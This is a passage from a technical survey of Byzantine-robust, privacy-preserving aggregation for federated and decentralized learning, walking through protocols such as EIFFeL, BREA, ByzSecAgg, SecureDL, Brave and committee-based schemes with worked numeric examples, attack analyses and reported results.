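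With private links and a broadcast channel, the full protocol tolerates any Byzantine minority, which raises the limit for 100 peers from 33 to 49. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, 1998) later showed that one of the protocol's building blocks is insecure against an attacker that chooses which peers to corrupt while the protocol is running, and proposed faster, secure replacements.

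### Settling disputes

Suppose B claims that A sent it 60, while A insists that it sent 71. Nobody else saw the message. Liu uses tags to settle such disputes in *Collaborative attacks extend*, a set of slides on decentralized federated learning. All the other peers act as verifiers. Each chooses its own key and computes a tag jointly with the sender, using a protocol that reveals the tag only to the receiver. In a dispute, B shows each verifier the tag made with that verifier's key. If verifier C's key is 7 and 10, for example, the tag for 60 is 42. C concludes that A sent 60 if B can produce that tag, and votes against B otherwise. The peers remove whoever loses the majority vote and start the computation again.

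In the slides, the tag is the key times the share, with no added constant. This is insecure as written, because B could divide the tag by the share and learn the key. Liu ran the system on machines in three US states, but the slides don't include timings.

Digital signatures settle the same dispute more simply, because B can show everyone the share with A's signature on it. An ordinary encrypted link gives B no such evidence, because A and B encrypt and authenticate their messages with the same secret key. B knows that a message came from A only because B didn't write it, but C can't tell which of them did.

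Signatures can't show that a message never arrived. If B says it received nothing, the usual solution is to make A publish the share, as in BGW's complaint round. A loses little secrecy as long as no more than $t$ of its shares become known.

### Commitments and proofs about hidden values

Tags and error correction can't detect an invalid input, such as 53, if C shares it correctly. Detecting it requires C to prove something about its value without revealing the value. The proof starts with a commitment, a public number that ties C to one value.

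Feldman's version of verifiable secret sharing uses commitments to check shares without comparing rows and columns. Take the number 16 and calculate modulo 389, where the powers of 16 repeat every 97 steps. To share its secret with the line $5+3x$, A publishes $16^5 = 221$ and $16^3 = 206$. B, at $x=2$, holds the share 11 and checks that

$$16^{11} = 221 \times 206^2 \mod 389.$$

Both sides are 344. If A had sent 12, the left side would be 58. Each peer can check its share this way, as long as all the peers have seen the same two published numbers.

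The weakness is that anyone who guesses 5 can confirm it by computing $16^5$. A parameter rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker could try them all. A Pedersen commitment avoids this by adding a random number $r$ to hide the value $v$:

$$\text{commitment} = g^v h^r,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and nobody knows which power of one gives the other. Every value is then equally compatible with the commitment, but C can't find a second value that also fits. Multiplying several commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), participants publish a Pedersen commitment for every parameter of a rescaled update and another for its original length.

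A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between two limits. To show that its value is between 0 and 15, C commits to four bits and proves that they add up to the value when multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1. It also proves that each bit $b$ satisfies $b \times b = b$, which is true only of 0 and 1. Touat and colleagues need only this last test, because every input to their protocol is a bit. To show that $v$ is between 0 and 10, C proves that both $v$ and $10-v$ fit in four bits, which neither does when $v$ is 53.

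Many systems also limit the length of the whole update (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters). *Armadillo* (2025) limits both this length and the size of each parameter. A length test alone can fail because squares are computed modulo a fixed number. Modulo 97, for example, the square of 10 is 3, so a parameter of 10 would pass a test that allows squares of up to 25. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) checks the length of updates that participants split between two servers.

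### EIFFeL: checking updates on shares

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) combines most of these techniques in a federated system that can enforce any test made up of additions and multiplications. The server publishes the test, and the participants check each other's updates. This works as long as fewer than a third of the participants are malicious.

Suppose the test limits the squared length of a two-parameter update to 25, and a participant holds 3 and 4. Checking this takes two multiplications, $3 \times 3$ and $4 \times 4$. The participant finds the line that passes through its first factors, $f(1)=3$ and $f(2)=4$, which is $f(x)=x+2$. The second factors give an identical line $g$. The product $h(x)=(x+2)^2$ then contains both answers, $h(1)=9$ and $h(2)=16$. The participant shares its update and the coefficients of $h$. The others can compute their own shares of $f$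 and $g$ from the update. They check that

$$f(r) \times g(r) = h(r)$$

at a random point $r$. A cheat that holds 3 and 9 might submit a false $h$ with $h(2)=16$ instead of 81. But two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so the lie survives for at most two of the 97 possible values of $r$. One random point, and one Beaver triple, are enough to check thousands of multiplications. In the experiments, which used a 56-bit prime, the chance of missing a lie was about one in a trillion.

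The whole protocol has four rounds:

1. Participants publish their public keys, and the server publishes the test.
2. Each participant encrypts shares of its update and proof for the others and posts them on a public bulletin board, together with Feldman's check values.
3. Participants check their shares and flag anyone who sent a bad one. They then post their results at the point $r$, and the server combines these, correcting any false ones.
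4. Participants add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server recovers the total, again with error correction.

Flags work much like BGW's complaints. Let $m$ be the maximum number of malicious participants. If more than $m$ participants flag a sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server excludes the sender. If between 1 and $m$ participants do, the sender must publish the disputed shares for everyone to check. The server also excludes anyone who flags more than $m$ others. If the server wrongly excludes a participant after the proof check, that participant can point to the posted results, and everyone then stops the protocol.

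A system that can detect bad updates but not remove them has to abandon the round, so a single malicious participant could block training indefinitely.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the system with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. To save time, they compressed the updates by random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles.

| Dataset | Model parameters | Values after compression | Time per round | Traffic per participant |
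|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 5,000 | 10.7 s | 65.8 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 273,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |

On the first two datasets, accuracy was close to what the same tests achieved on unprotected updates. On CIFAR-10 it was about 7% lower, which they link to compressing 273,000 parameters to 10,000 values. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of values, so without compression each participant in the CIFAR-10 experiment would transfer about 3.6 GB per round. Time grows roughly with the square of the number of participants and reached 10.4 seconds for 250 participants and 1,000 values.

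Another limitation is that the server needs a clean public dataset to set the bounds in its tests. Feldman's check values also appear to let anyone test guesses about a coarsely rounded parameter. The protocol relies on the server to reject bad updates, even though the server may try to spy on participants. Without a server, the peers would have to agree on $r$ themselves, and only after everyone had posted a proof, because a cheater who knew $r$ in advance could choose a false $h$ that passes the check at $r$.

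### Late shares in EByFTVeS

A malicious dealer can also use timing to get a harmful update past commitment checks. *EByFTVeS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack on serverless training in which peers publish shares and commitments through a Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus system, which gives everyone the same record. The dealer waits until the others have published, recovers the honest updates from their shares, and designs its own update to do as much damage as possible. If the peers reject updates whose direction differs too much from that of the honest ones, the dealer turns its update as far as the test allows and keeps its length normal. It then publishes correct shares and commitments at the last moment, and these pass every check because the dealer did commit to the update it shared.

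The repair finalizes the set of updates before anyone can read them. Dealers encrypt each share for its receiver and submit all the shares and commitments together. Each peer collects submissions from more than two thirds of the peers and sends its list to a leader. The leader combines the lists, keeping every submission that appears on more than a third of them. At least $2f+1$ of the $3f+1$ peers must confirm the result, where $f$ is the maximum number of Byzantine peers. The peers ignore anything that arrives later.

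Li and colleagues tested the attack with three image models on three datasets. For a ResNet model on Fashion-MNIST, the results were:

| | Final accuracy | Rounds to reach 89% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 23 |
| Attack | 89.4% | 48 |
| Attack with the repair | 90.6% | 22 |

The attack doubled the training time but lowered accuracy by only about one point. On MNIST, an easier task, the same model needed ten rounds instead of eight to reach 98% accuracy. The repair brought both measures back to about where they were without an attack.

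The paper also reports that EByFTVeS summed three parties' data in about 0.01 seconds, compared with 655 seconds for MASCOT, a general protocol for secure multiparty computation. This comparison is weak evidence of efficiency because MASCOT also supports multiplication and tolerates a Byzantine majority, neither of which a simple sum requires.

### Harmful updates with valid proofs

After the repair, an attacker can still submit a harmful update that passes the test, but must choose it without seeing the other updates. If values may run from 0 to 10, C can share 10 instead of its true value of 3 and prove that 10 is in range. This raises the total from 16 to 23 without failing any check.

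Limits on the length of updates also leave Byzantine peers room to change the result. Suppose 100 peers send updates of length at most 1, and ten of them are Byzantine. By replacing an update of length 1 with its exact opposite, each Byzantine peer can change the sum by 2, so together they can move the average by 0.2. The average of the honest updates may itself be shorter than 0.2 if they point in different directions and partly cancel. In their definition of a correct result, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly allow the sum to include well-formed updates from malicious participants.

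Stricter proofs have the same problem. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that participants can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they carried out a training step correctly. But C could carry out every step correctly on images it had deliberately mislabelled.

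## Filtering harmful updates without seeing them

Peers have to compare well-formed updates to find outliers among them. Several protocols do this on shares or masked values, but most reveal some information in the process.

### Cheap and expensive operations

Peers can add shares without exchanging messages. Multiplying two hidden numbers takes a Beaver triple and an exchange of messages, but peers can compute many products in one exchange if none depends on another. The dot product of two updates with a million parameters therefore takes a million triples but only one exchange.

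Division is slower because peers have to build it from sums and products. In SecureDL, Ghavamipour and colleagues' protocol for decentralized learning, peers invert a hidden number $X$ with Newton's method. They choose a public constant $c$, start with $B = 1/c$ and $M = X/c$, and repeat

$$B \leftarrow 2B - BM, \qquad M \leftarrow 2M - M^2.$$

For $X=5$ and $c=10$, $B$ goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.1875, 0.1992 and 0.199997, approaching 1/5. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the peers can't combine steps into one exchange. They also can't see how close $B$ is to $1/X$, so they always run a fixed number of steps, about 15. A square root takes another 15 steps.

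Comparisons are difficult because a share doesn't reveal the size of the number it belongs to. SecureDL's method uses the fact that a sum has wrapped around the modulus exactly when it is smaller than each of the numbers added. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 wraps around to 13, while 20 + 30 gives 50 without wrapping. Testing this on hidden numbers still requires working through their bits.

To find the median of 100 values by comparing every pair, peers need 4,950 comparisons for each parameter, or about five billion for a million parameters. More efficient sorting methods still need hundreds per parameter. Krum also involves 4,950 pairs, but they are pairs of whole updates. Peers can compute the distances between them using multiplications, which take little computation, and the number of comparisons needed afterward doesn't depend on model size.

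Most protocols in this section therefore use distances or angles between whole updates. Touat and colleagues judge several other robust rules too demanding to run on shares. The geometric median requires dividing by hidden distances, and CafCor's filter repeatedly searches for the direction of greatest spread. Touat and colleagues' own protocol avoids sorting by computing a median from counts.

### Two servers that don't collude

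An early solution used two servers. In the protocol of He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, each participant splits its update into two additive shares and sends one to each server. The servers then work together:

1. They use Beaver triples to compute the squared distance between every pair of updates. Only the second server sees the results.
2. The second server runs Krum or another distance-based rule, which gives each update a weight. It splits the weights into shares too.
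3. The servers multiply the hidden weights by the hidden updates and add up the results. The first server recovers the total and publishes it.

The result is exactly what the same rule would give on unprotected updates. The method tolerates Byzantine participants as long as they are fewer than half of the total. Participants upload at most about twice as much data as they would without protection. But the servers must follow the protocol and not collude with each other, and all links must be secure.

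### What distances disclose

The second server learns how far apart the updates are. The paper argues that this has little effect on privacy, since the same distance can result from a small difference in every parameter or a large difference in one. That is true of a single distance, but several distances together can reveal much more.

In the earlier example, A, B and C hold 5, 8 and 3, so the distances are 3 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. If the server learns that A holds 5, it can work out that B and C hold either 8 and 3 or 2 and 7. A published total of 16 would rule out the second possibility. Xia's master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Byzantine-Resilient and Information-Theoretically Private Federated Learning* (2024), warns that revealing distances can be extremely harmful if the server obtains even one update.

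With more parameters, a server can learn exact values by using accomplices, which the two-server protocol allows. Suppose an honest participant holds the update (3, 4), one accomplice submits (0, 0), and another submits (1, 0). The accomplices' squared distances from the honest update are 25 and 20. If the honest update's first parameter is $x_1$, the first squared distance minus the second is $2x_1 - 1$. The difference here is 5, so $x_1$ is 3. The same two accomplices reveal the first parameter of every honest update in that round, and each further accomplice can reveal another parameter.

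### BREA and ByzSecAgg

BREA, published in 2020, needs only one server. As Xia describes it, participants send each other verifiable Shamir shares of their updates and compute distances on the shares they hold. The server recovers the distances, runs Krum and announces which updates it selected. The participants then add up their shares of those updates, and the server recovers the total.

BREA doesn't need Beaver triples to compute distances. Recall that A shared its 5 with the line $5+3x$ and B shared its 8 with $8+10x$, modulo 97. The difference between these lines is $-3-7x$. Each participant squares the difference between its two shares, which gives 3, 95, 91 and 88 for the four participants. These values lie on the curve

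$$(-3-7x)^2 = 9 + 42x + 49x^2,$$

and the constant term, 9, is the squared distance. Squaring doubles the degree of the polynomial, so the server needs more shares. BREA therefore requires at least $2B+2T+P+1$ participants to cope with $B$ Byzantine participants, $T$ colluders and $P$ dropouts.

The server can also learn more than the distance, because it can factor the curve and find that the slopes of the two lines differ by 7. The slopes hide the updates, so they should stay secret. Adding a random curve with a constant term of zero prevents this leak. For example, adding $20x+61x^2$ gives $9+62x+13x^2$, which has the same constant term but no longer reveals the slopes.

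Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, reduced the traffic by cutting each update into $K$ pieces and packing them into one polynomial. Packing makes distances harder to compute because a product mixes the pieces. Their solution is to share the pieces twice, the second time in reverse order. If two updates differ by 3 in one piece and 4 in the other, the product is

$$(3+4x)(4+3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x^2.$$

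The middle coefficient, 25, is the squared distance, $3^2+4^2$. Random terms hide the other coefficients.

With 100 participants, of whom 15 are Byzantine, 15 collude and 19 drop out, ByzSecAgg can split each million-parameter update into ten pieces. According to Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues' formulas, each participant then sends about 20 million numbers, compared with 100 million in BREA. The commitments that make the shares verifiable shrink from 1.5 billion numbers to 8,800, because their size no longer depends on the update's length. The server still learns the distance between every pair of updates.

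### Filtering without revealing distances

In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025) present two protocols, ByITFL and LoByITFL, that reveal only the final result to the server. The server needs a small trusted dataset that represents everyone's data. It trains on this dataset to produce a reference update, an idea from the earlier method FLTrust.

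FLTrust compares the direction of each update $w$ with that of the reference $r$ using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w, r) = \frac{w \cdot r}{\|w\|\,\|r\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FLTrust uses the cosine as the update's weight, or zero if the cosine is negative.

Both protocols avoid operations that are slow on shares. Participants scale their updates to a standard length before sharing them, so the others only have to check the length, and the cosine is a dot product. Setting negative weights to zero would need a comparison, so *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) replaces this rule with a polynomial approximation, which needs only sums and products.

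A polynomial of higher degree can approximate the original rule more closely, but ByITFL then tolerates fewer Byzantine participants. With 100 participants, ten colluders, no dropouts, unsplit updates and a polynomial of degree 3, it tolerates 24. Its traffic per participant grows with at least the cube of the number of participants, while the total traffic of *LoByITFL* grows only with the square. LoByITFL needs at least $B+T+P+1$ participants, so 89 of 100 could be Byzantine in the same example. But it requires a trusted third party to hand out enough Beaver triples for every round before training starts.

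LoByITFL can tolerate a Byzantine majority because it compares updates with a trusted reference instead of with each other. A decentralized network has no server to provide that reference, but each peer can use its own update.

### SecureDL step by step

SecureDL uses this idea in a network where every peer is linked to every other. In each round:

1. Each peer trains on its own data and sends additive shares of its update to all the others.
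2. For each receiver and each other peer, all the peers jointly compute the cosine between the two updates on shares. This takes a dot product, two square roots and a division.
3. They compare the hidden cosine with a public threshold between 0 and 1, and replace the update with zero if its cosine is lower.
4. They rescale each accepted update to the length of the receiver's own update.
5. They average the accepted updates with the receiver's own and reveal the result to the receiver.

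Suppose the receiver's update is (3, 4) and the cosine similarity threshold is 0.5. An update of (−30, −40) has a cosine of −1 and fails. An update of (40, 30) has a cosine of 0.96, so it passes and is scaled down to (4, 3).

The pseudocode has peers rescale only the updates that pass, so they apparently learn which updates passed. It also divides the sum by the total number of peers, which would make the average too small whenever some updates fail. The convergence proof instead divides by the number of accepted updates.

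Giving each peer its own average can weaken privacy. Suppose two colluding peers accept the same updates, except that one also accepts C's. Each can subtract its own update from its average and undo the rescaling. The difference between their results is C's update scaled to length 1. They learn its exact direction, which is most of what an attacker needs for gradient inversion.

Ghavamipour and colleagues tested SecureDL with ten peers on four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All peers had similar data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine peers in the single attacks and four in the combined attack. The trimmed mean had no privacy protection.

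| Attack | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | SecureDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.21% | 83.28% | 82.29% |
| Reversed signs | 53.83% | 81.86% | 81.38% |
| Enlarged updates | 13.43% | 81.57% | 76.41% |
| Gaussian noise | 16.32% | 81.26% | 81.59% |
| False labels | 60.27% | 81.34% | 75.12% |
| Combination | 10.16% | 80.07% | 80.06% |

SecureDL usually came close to the trimmed mean, but it was about six points worse against false labels and five points worse against enlarged updates. The second result is surprising, since rescaling should undo a simple enlargement. On SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, SecureDL's accuracy under attack was between 90% and 96%.

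The filter took about 2.2 seconds per round for ten peers on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 seconds for 30. With 30 peers, rescaling took 9.1 seconds and computing cosines took 5.6. Comparisons took only 1.1 seconds, because each pair of peers needs just one in each direction, at about 1.3 milliseconds each. At that rate, comparing every pair of 30 peers on each of a million parameters would take about six days, although processing comparisons in batches would be faster. The timings exclude preparing Beaver triples and were measured on a local network. Traffic grows with the cube of the number of peers, so 30 peers produce about 27 times as much as ten.

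### Can it withstand 80% Byzantine peers?

Ghavamipour and colleagues say that SecureDL works even if 80% of peers are Byzantine. In their MNIST experiments with up to that proportion of Byzantine peers, its accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of Mozi, an unprotected method that stayed above 94%. An honest peer doesn't need an honest majority because it judges other peers' updates against its own.

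The filter works best when honest peers have similar data, as they did in the experiments. If their data differ, honest updates may point in different directions and fail the test. The convergence proof also assumes that all the data come from the same distribution and that the error function is strongly convex, which isn't true of neural networks. The paper doesn't report how accurate a peer's model would be if the peer rejected all updates from others and trained alone, which might be enough for a good result on MNIST.

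The filtering also depends on attackers carrying out the joint computation correctly. The protocol that Ghavamipour and colleagues implemented is secure only against peers that follow it. A Byzantine peer that breaks the protocol could change the result of the test by altering one share. If the hidden cosine is −1, for example, adding 2 to one share changes the cosine to 1. Touat and colleagues describe SecureDL's framework as maliciously secure, but in the SecureDL paper, protection against altered shares is only a possible extension that would use authentication tags. Even with tags, a single peer could still stop the round by withholding a share. The experiments therefore support the claim only for attackers that submit bad updates but otherwise follow the protocol.

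Touat and colleagues also object that filtering by cosine has no formal robustness guarantee. An example shows that such filtering can't satisfy the robustness inequality introduced earlier. Suppose four honest peers all hold (1, 0), a Byzantine peer sends (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.5. The honest updates have zero variance, so a robust rule must return exactly (1, 0). But the false update has a cosine of 0.6 with the honest ones, so it passes and moves the average to (0.92, 0.16). The same problem arises with any threshold below 1.

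The error grows with more attackers. If two of ten peers are honest and the other eight send (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.68, 0.64), which points 43 degrees away from the honest direction. When peers have similar data, attackers can estimate the honest direction by training on their own. None of the attacks in the SecureDL experiments was designed to stay just above the threshold.

SecureDL's convergence theorem, adapted from FLTrust, bounds the final error for any number of attackers under its assumptions, but this bound doesn't ensure that the model is accurate.

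### Brave: trimming by masked comparison

In *Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), peers compare masked numbers directly instead of comparing shares, which makes a trimmed mean practical.

Suppose six peers, A to F, hold the values 5, 8, 3, 6, 4 and 9 for one parameter, and at most one peer is Byzantine. Each peer first broadcasts a Pedersen commitment to its value through a consensus protocol.

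A and B then compare their numbers with the help of the others:

1. A picks the mask 30 and sends B 5 + 30 = 35. B picks the mask 20 and sends A 8 + 20 = 28.
2. A adds its own mask to B's message and gets 58. It sends this to everyone except B.
3. B does the same with A's message and gets 55. It sends this to everyone except A.

The other peers now have A's and B's numbers, both masked by 50. They check the masked numbers against the commitments, see that B's is larger, and broadcast this result. A peer accepts a result after receiving it more than $2f$ times, where $f$ is the maximum number of Byzantine peers.

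After all pairs have done this, the peers sort the six numbers and drop the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest, here F's 9 and C's 3. The other four peers use pairwise masks to add up their numbers, as in the protocols described earlier. The total is 23, so the average is 5.75. Everyone checks the total against the commitments and can also use them to identify a peer that changed its number.

Brave needs more than $3f+2$ peers. The $2$ accounts for the two peers being compared, who don't vote on their own result. That leaves at least $N-2-f$ honest voters, and this number must be more than $2f$ for the correct result to win.

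Xu and colleagues tested Brave with ten peers, two of them Byzantine, on similar data. On MNIST, reversed signs reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 97.4% to 11.4%, while Brave reached 97.0% under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, strong Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 63.9% to 10.0%, while Brave reached 61.9%. In every test with two attackers, Brave stayed within about three points of plain averaging without an attack. With four attackers, more than Brave is designed for, training could fail to converge.

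The paper gives no timings and leaves reducing the protocol's complexity to future work. Each peer sends a masked update to every other peer, then forwards each update it receives to every other peer except the update's owner. With 100 peers, each one sends 9,801 full-length updates per round. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, that would be 39 gigabytes per peer, not counting commitments.

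Brave also has a serious privacy flaw. It is meant to reveal only the order of the numbers, but C can subtract 55 from 58 and learn that B's number is exactly 3 more than A's. From the other comparisons, it learns that D's is 1 more than A's, E's is 1 less and F's is 4 more. If A's number is $a$, the published total is

$$a + (a+3) + (a+1) + (a-1) = 4a + 3 = 23,$$

so A holds 5. C can then work out that B, D, E and F hold 8, 6, 4 and 9. Any honest-but-curious peer can do this for every parameter without an accomplice. Xu and colleagues' privacy proof treats each masked message separately and doesn't consider that two of them have the same mask.

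Anyone who can read the links can also work out the numbers. An eavesdropper who sees 35, 28 and 55 can compute 35 + 28 − 55 = 8, which is B's number. A can do the same if C passes on the 55. Xu and colleagues rule out both cases by assuming that curious peers don't collude and can't read each other's messages.

A comparison that revealed only the order would be safer, but it could still leak data. In a language model, if only one peer's data contain a certain word, the others may have gradients of zero in that word's row of the input layer. That peer would then rank first or last on nearly every parameter in the row, which could reveal that its data contain the word.

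### What each method reveals

The table lists what each method reveals besides its final result. The last column assumes 100 participants and no dropouts. For BREA, ByzSecAgg, ByITFL and LoByITFL, it also assumes ten colluders and unsplit updates, and for ByITFL a polynomial of degree 3.

| Method | What it reveals | To whom | Byzantine participants tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-server protocol | All pairwise distances | The second server | 49 |
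| BREA | All pairwise distances and some information about the shares | The server | 39 |
| ByzSecAgg | All pairwise distances | The server | 39, or 30 with ten pieces |
| ByITFL | Nothing more | – | 24, with a trusted dataset |
| LoByITFL | Nothing more | – | 89, with a trusted dataset and a trusted third party |
| SecureDL | Apparently, which updates passed | All peers | 99 claimed, if they follow the joint computation |
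| Brave | Exact differences between updates, and therefore the updates themselves | Every peer | 32 |

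## Using committees in large networks

In SecureDL and Brave, every peer helps check every other peer's update, which is practical for ten peers but not for thousands. A large network can instead choose a committee, a small group of random peers that holds shares of everyone's updates and runs the robust aggregation rule for the whole network.

Touat and colleagues calculate that when a group of $m$ peers checks one hidden number with verifiable secret sharing, each member sends and receives on the order of $m^2$ numbers. If all $n$ peers check one number from each peer, each of them handles about $n \times n^2 = n^3$ numbers. If a committee of $m$ peers checks them instead, each member handles about $nm^2$. Going from 10 peers to 1,000 multiplies the traffic per checking peer by a million when everyone checks, but by a hundred when a committee of fixed size does.

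### How large a committee must be

A random draw could give Byzantine peers control of the committee. Suppose 10 of 100 peers are Byzantine, and the network draws a committee of five that needs an honest majority. Of the 75,287,520 possible committees, 499,752 contain at least three Byzantine peers, so the chance of drawing one of these is 0.66%. If the peers draw a new committee in each of 100 rounds, they have a 49% chance of drawing at least one committee with a Byzantine majority.

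Larger committees are much less likely to have a Byzantine majority. With nine members, the chance falls to one in 2,843. Designers often aim for $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. If 10% of a large network is Byzantine, a committee of 46 is just enough to meet this target, whether the network has ten thousand peers or ten million.

The required size also depends on how many Byzantine members the committee can tolerate. In the first example, a committee of five that could tolerate only one would fail 7.7% of the time instead of 0.66%.

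### One committee for the whole network

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, designed a committee protocol for groups such as competing banks, which might not trust any one of their members to run a server. Each round has five steps:

1. The peers elect a committee at random.
2. Each peer trains on its own data and preprocesses its update.
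3. It splits the result into verifiable Shamir shares and sends one to each committee member.
4. It proves to the committee, in zero knowledge, that the result is valid.
5. The committee runs the robust rule on the shares. Each member sends the outcome to all peers, who accept the version that most members sent.

To elect the committee, every peer picks random bits and publishes a commitment to them. Once all the commitments are published, the peers reveal their bits, and a hash of all the bits determines the committee. If even one peer picked its bits at random, nobody could have predicted the hash when making a commitment.

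Franzese and colleagues don't explain what happens if a peer then refuses to reveal its bits. If the others simply leave those bits out, 40 Byzantine peers could wait until everyone else has revealed theirs, then test all $2^{40}$ combinations of revealing and withholding. They would have a good chance of finding one that gives them control of the committee. The peers could prevent this by sharing their random bits beforehand with verifiable secret sharing, so that the others could recover any bits a peer withheld.

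Touat and colleagues note that the paper also doesn't specify how committee members verify their shares. A committee of 46 with an honest majority can have up to 22 Byzantine members, but the BGW method only works if fewer than a third are Byzantine. The committee would need something like Rabin and Ben-Or's authenticated shares.

### Computational surjectivity

A robust rule usually processes each update separately, for example by clipping it, before combining them. Doing this on shares would take a lot of resources, so Franzese and colleagues let each peer preprocess its own update. But a Byzantine peer could then preprocess its update incorrectly. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation would prevent this but take a lot of computation.

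Often the proof isn't necessary. Let $f$ be the preprocessing function, which turns an update from the set $U$ into a result in the set $V$. Franzese and colleagues call $f$ computationally surjective if an efficient algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ can find, for every $v$ in $V$, an update that produces it:

$$f(\mathcal{A}(v)) = v.$$

Any result in $V$ is then the correct result for some update. A Byzantine peer could have submitted that update, and the robust rule already accounts for false updates. The committee therefore only has to check that the result belongs to $V$.

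The simplest example is robust stochastic aggregation, or RSA (unrelated to the encryption method of the same name). Each peer keeps its own model and votes on whether each parameter of the common model is too high or too low. Its vote is the sign of $w-u$, where $w$ is the common value and $u$ is the peer's own value.

Suppose the common value is 5 and a Byzantine peer holds 8. The correct vote is the sign of 5 − 8, which is −1. If the peer votes +1 instead, the effect is the same as if it had held 4 and voted correctly. Cheating in the calculation therefore gains the peer nothing that it couldn't gain by lying about its value. This would not be true of a vote of 50, because no value produces it.

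Peers submit each vote as a hidden bit $b$, and the committee checks that $b(1-b)$ is zero. To save work, it checks many bits at once by multiplying each product by a random number and revealing only the sum. Suppose a peer submits 1, 0 and 3. The first two products are zero and the third is −6. If the random number for the third is 40, the sum is −240, or 51 modulo 97, so the check fails. The 3 would pass only if its random number were zero, which is very unlikely with a large modulus.

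Clipping normally limits the length of the whole difference between two models, but that limit is harder to prove, so this method needs a different form of clipping. Franzese and colleagues limit each parameter's difference to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ and encode it as 32 bits. Every combination of bits is then a valid value, so the committee only has to check the bits.

Clipping each parameter separately weakens the protection, because an attacker can push every parameter to its limit at once. With 100,000 parameters, the resulting difference is about 316 times as long as $\tau$. The existing robustness proof for clipping doesn't cover this version, so Franzese and colleagues rely on experiments instead.

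They also adapted FLTrust, which weights updates by their similarity to a reference update. All peers compute this reference from a public dataset and rotate their own updates so that the reference lies along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then the first coordinate of the rotated update. However, the committee still has to multiply hidden weights by hidden updates, so fewer than a third of its members may be Byzantine, and it needs 121 members instead of 46.

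### Speed and accuracy with one committee

With RSA, 1,000 peers and 100,000 parameters, aggregation took roughly 46 seconds of CPU time per round. This covers one committee member's local computation but not the time to send messages. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of peers and the number of parameters.

RSA was about 30 times as fast per round as the new form of clipping and six times as fast as FLTrust, because it needs only one bit per parameter. But it learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. Franzese and colleagues say that training typically takes more than 1,000 rounds. At 46 seconds per round, 1,000 rounds would take nearly 13 hours of CPU time.

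The following table gives the highest accuracy reached with clipping in a network of 50 peers, ten of them Byzantine. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 categories. In an inner product manipulation (IPM) attack, Byzantine peers send updates that point against the average of the honest updates.

| Attack | EMNIST, similar data | EMNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-100, similar data |
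|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68% | 91.69% | 48.04% |
| Reversed signs | 91.09% | 91.07% | 33.77% |
| False labels | 90.83% | 90.88% | 44.94% |
| IPM | 91.20% | 91.19% | 45.64% |
| ALIE | 91.43% | 87.20% | 32.77% |

The attacks had little effect on EMNIST, except for ALIE when peers' data differed. On CIFAR-100, sign reversal and ALIE lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These experiments are probably a weak test of clipping itself, because $\tau$ was 1,000, far larger than ordinary gradients.

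Committee members can also drop out. To tolerate the loss of 10% of its honest ones, the committee has to grow from 46 to 60 members, or from 121 to 218 for FLTrust.

A single committee remains a bottleneck in very large networks, because each member receives a share of every parameter from every peer. If RSA is used with 1,000 peers, 100,000 parameters and eight bytes per share, each member receives 800 megabytes per round, before any checks. With a million peers, each would receive 800 gigabytes.

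### Finding a median by counting

GISKARD, a protocol by Touat and colleagues, spreads this work over many committees. It computes the median of each parameter without sorting, by repeatedly asking all peers whether their value is at most some number $p$. If more than half answer yes, the median is at most $p$; otherwise, it is higher. Each round halves the range in which the median can lie.

Suppose four honest peers hold 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the range runs from 0 to 16. A fifth peer is Byzantine and always answers no, as if its value were very large. A count of at least three is a majority.

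| Range | $p$ | Honest peers answering yes | Byzantine answer | Count | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 8 | 4 | No | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 0 to 8 | 4 | 2 | No | 2 | 4 to 8 |
| 4 to 8 | 6 | 4 | No | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 3 | No | 3 | 4 to 5 |

The result is the middle of the last range, 4.5, which is within half a unit of the true median, 5. If the Byzantine peer had always answered yes, the search would have ended with the range 3 to 4 and a result of 3.5.

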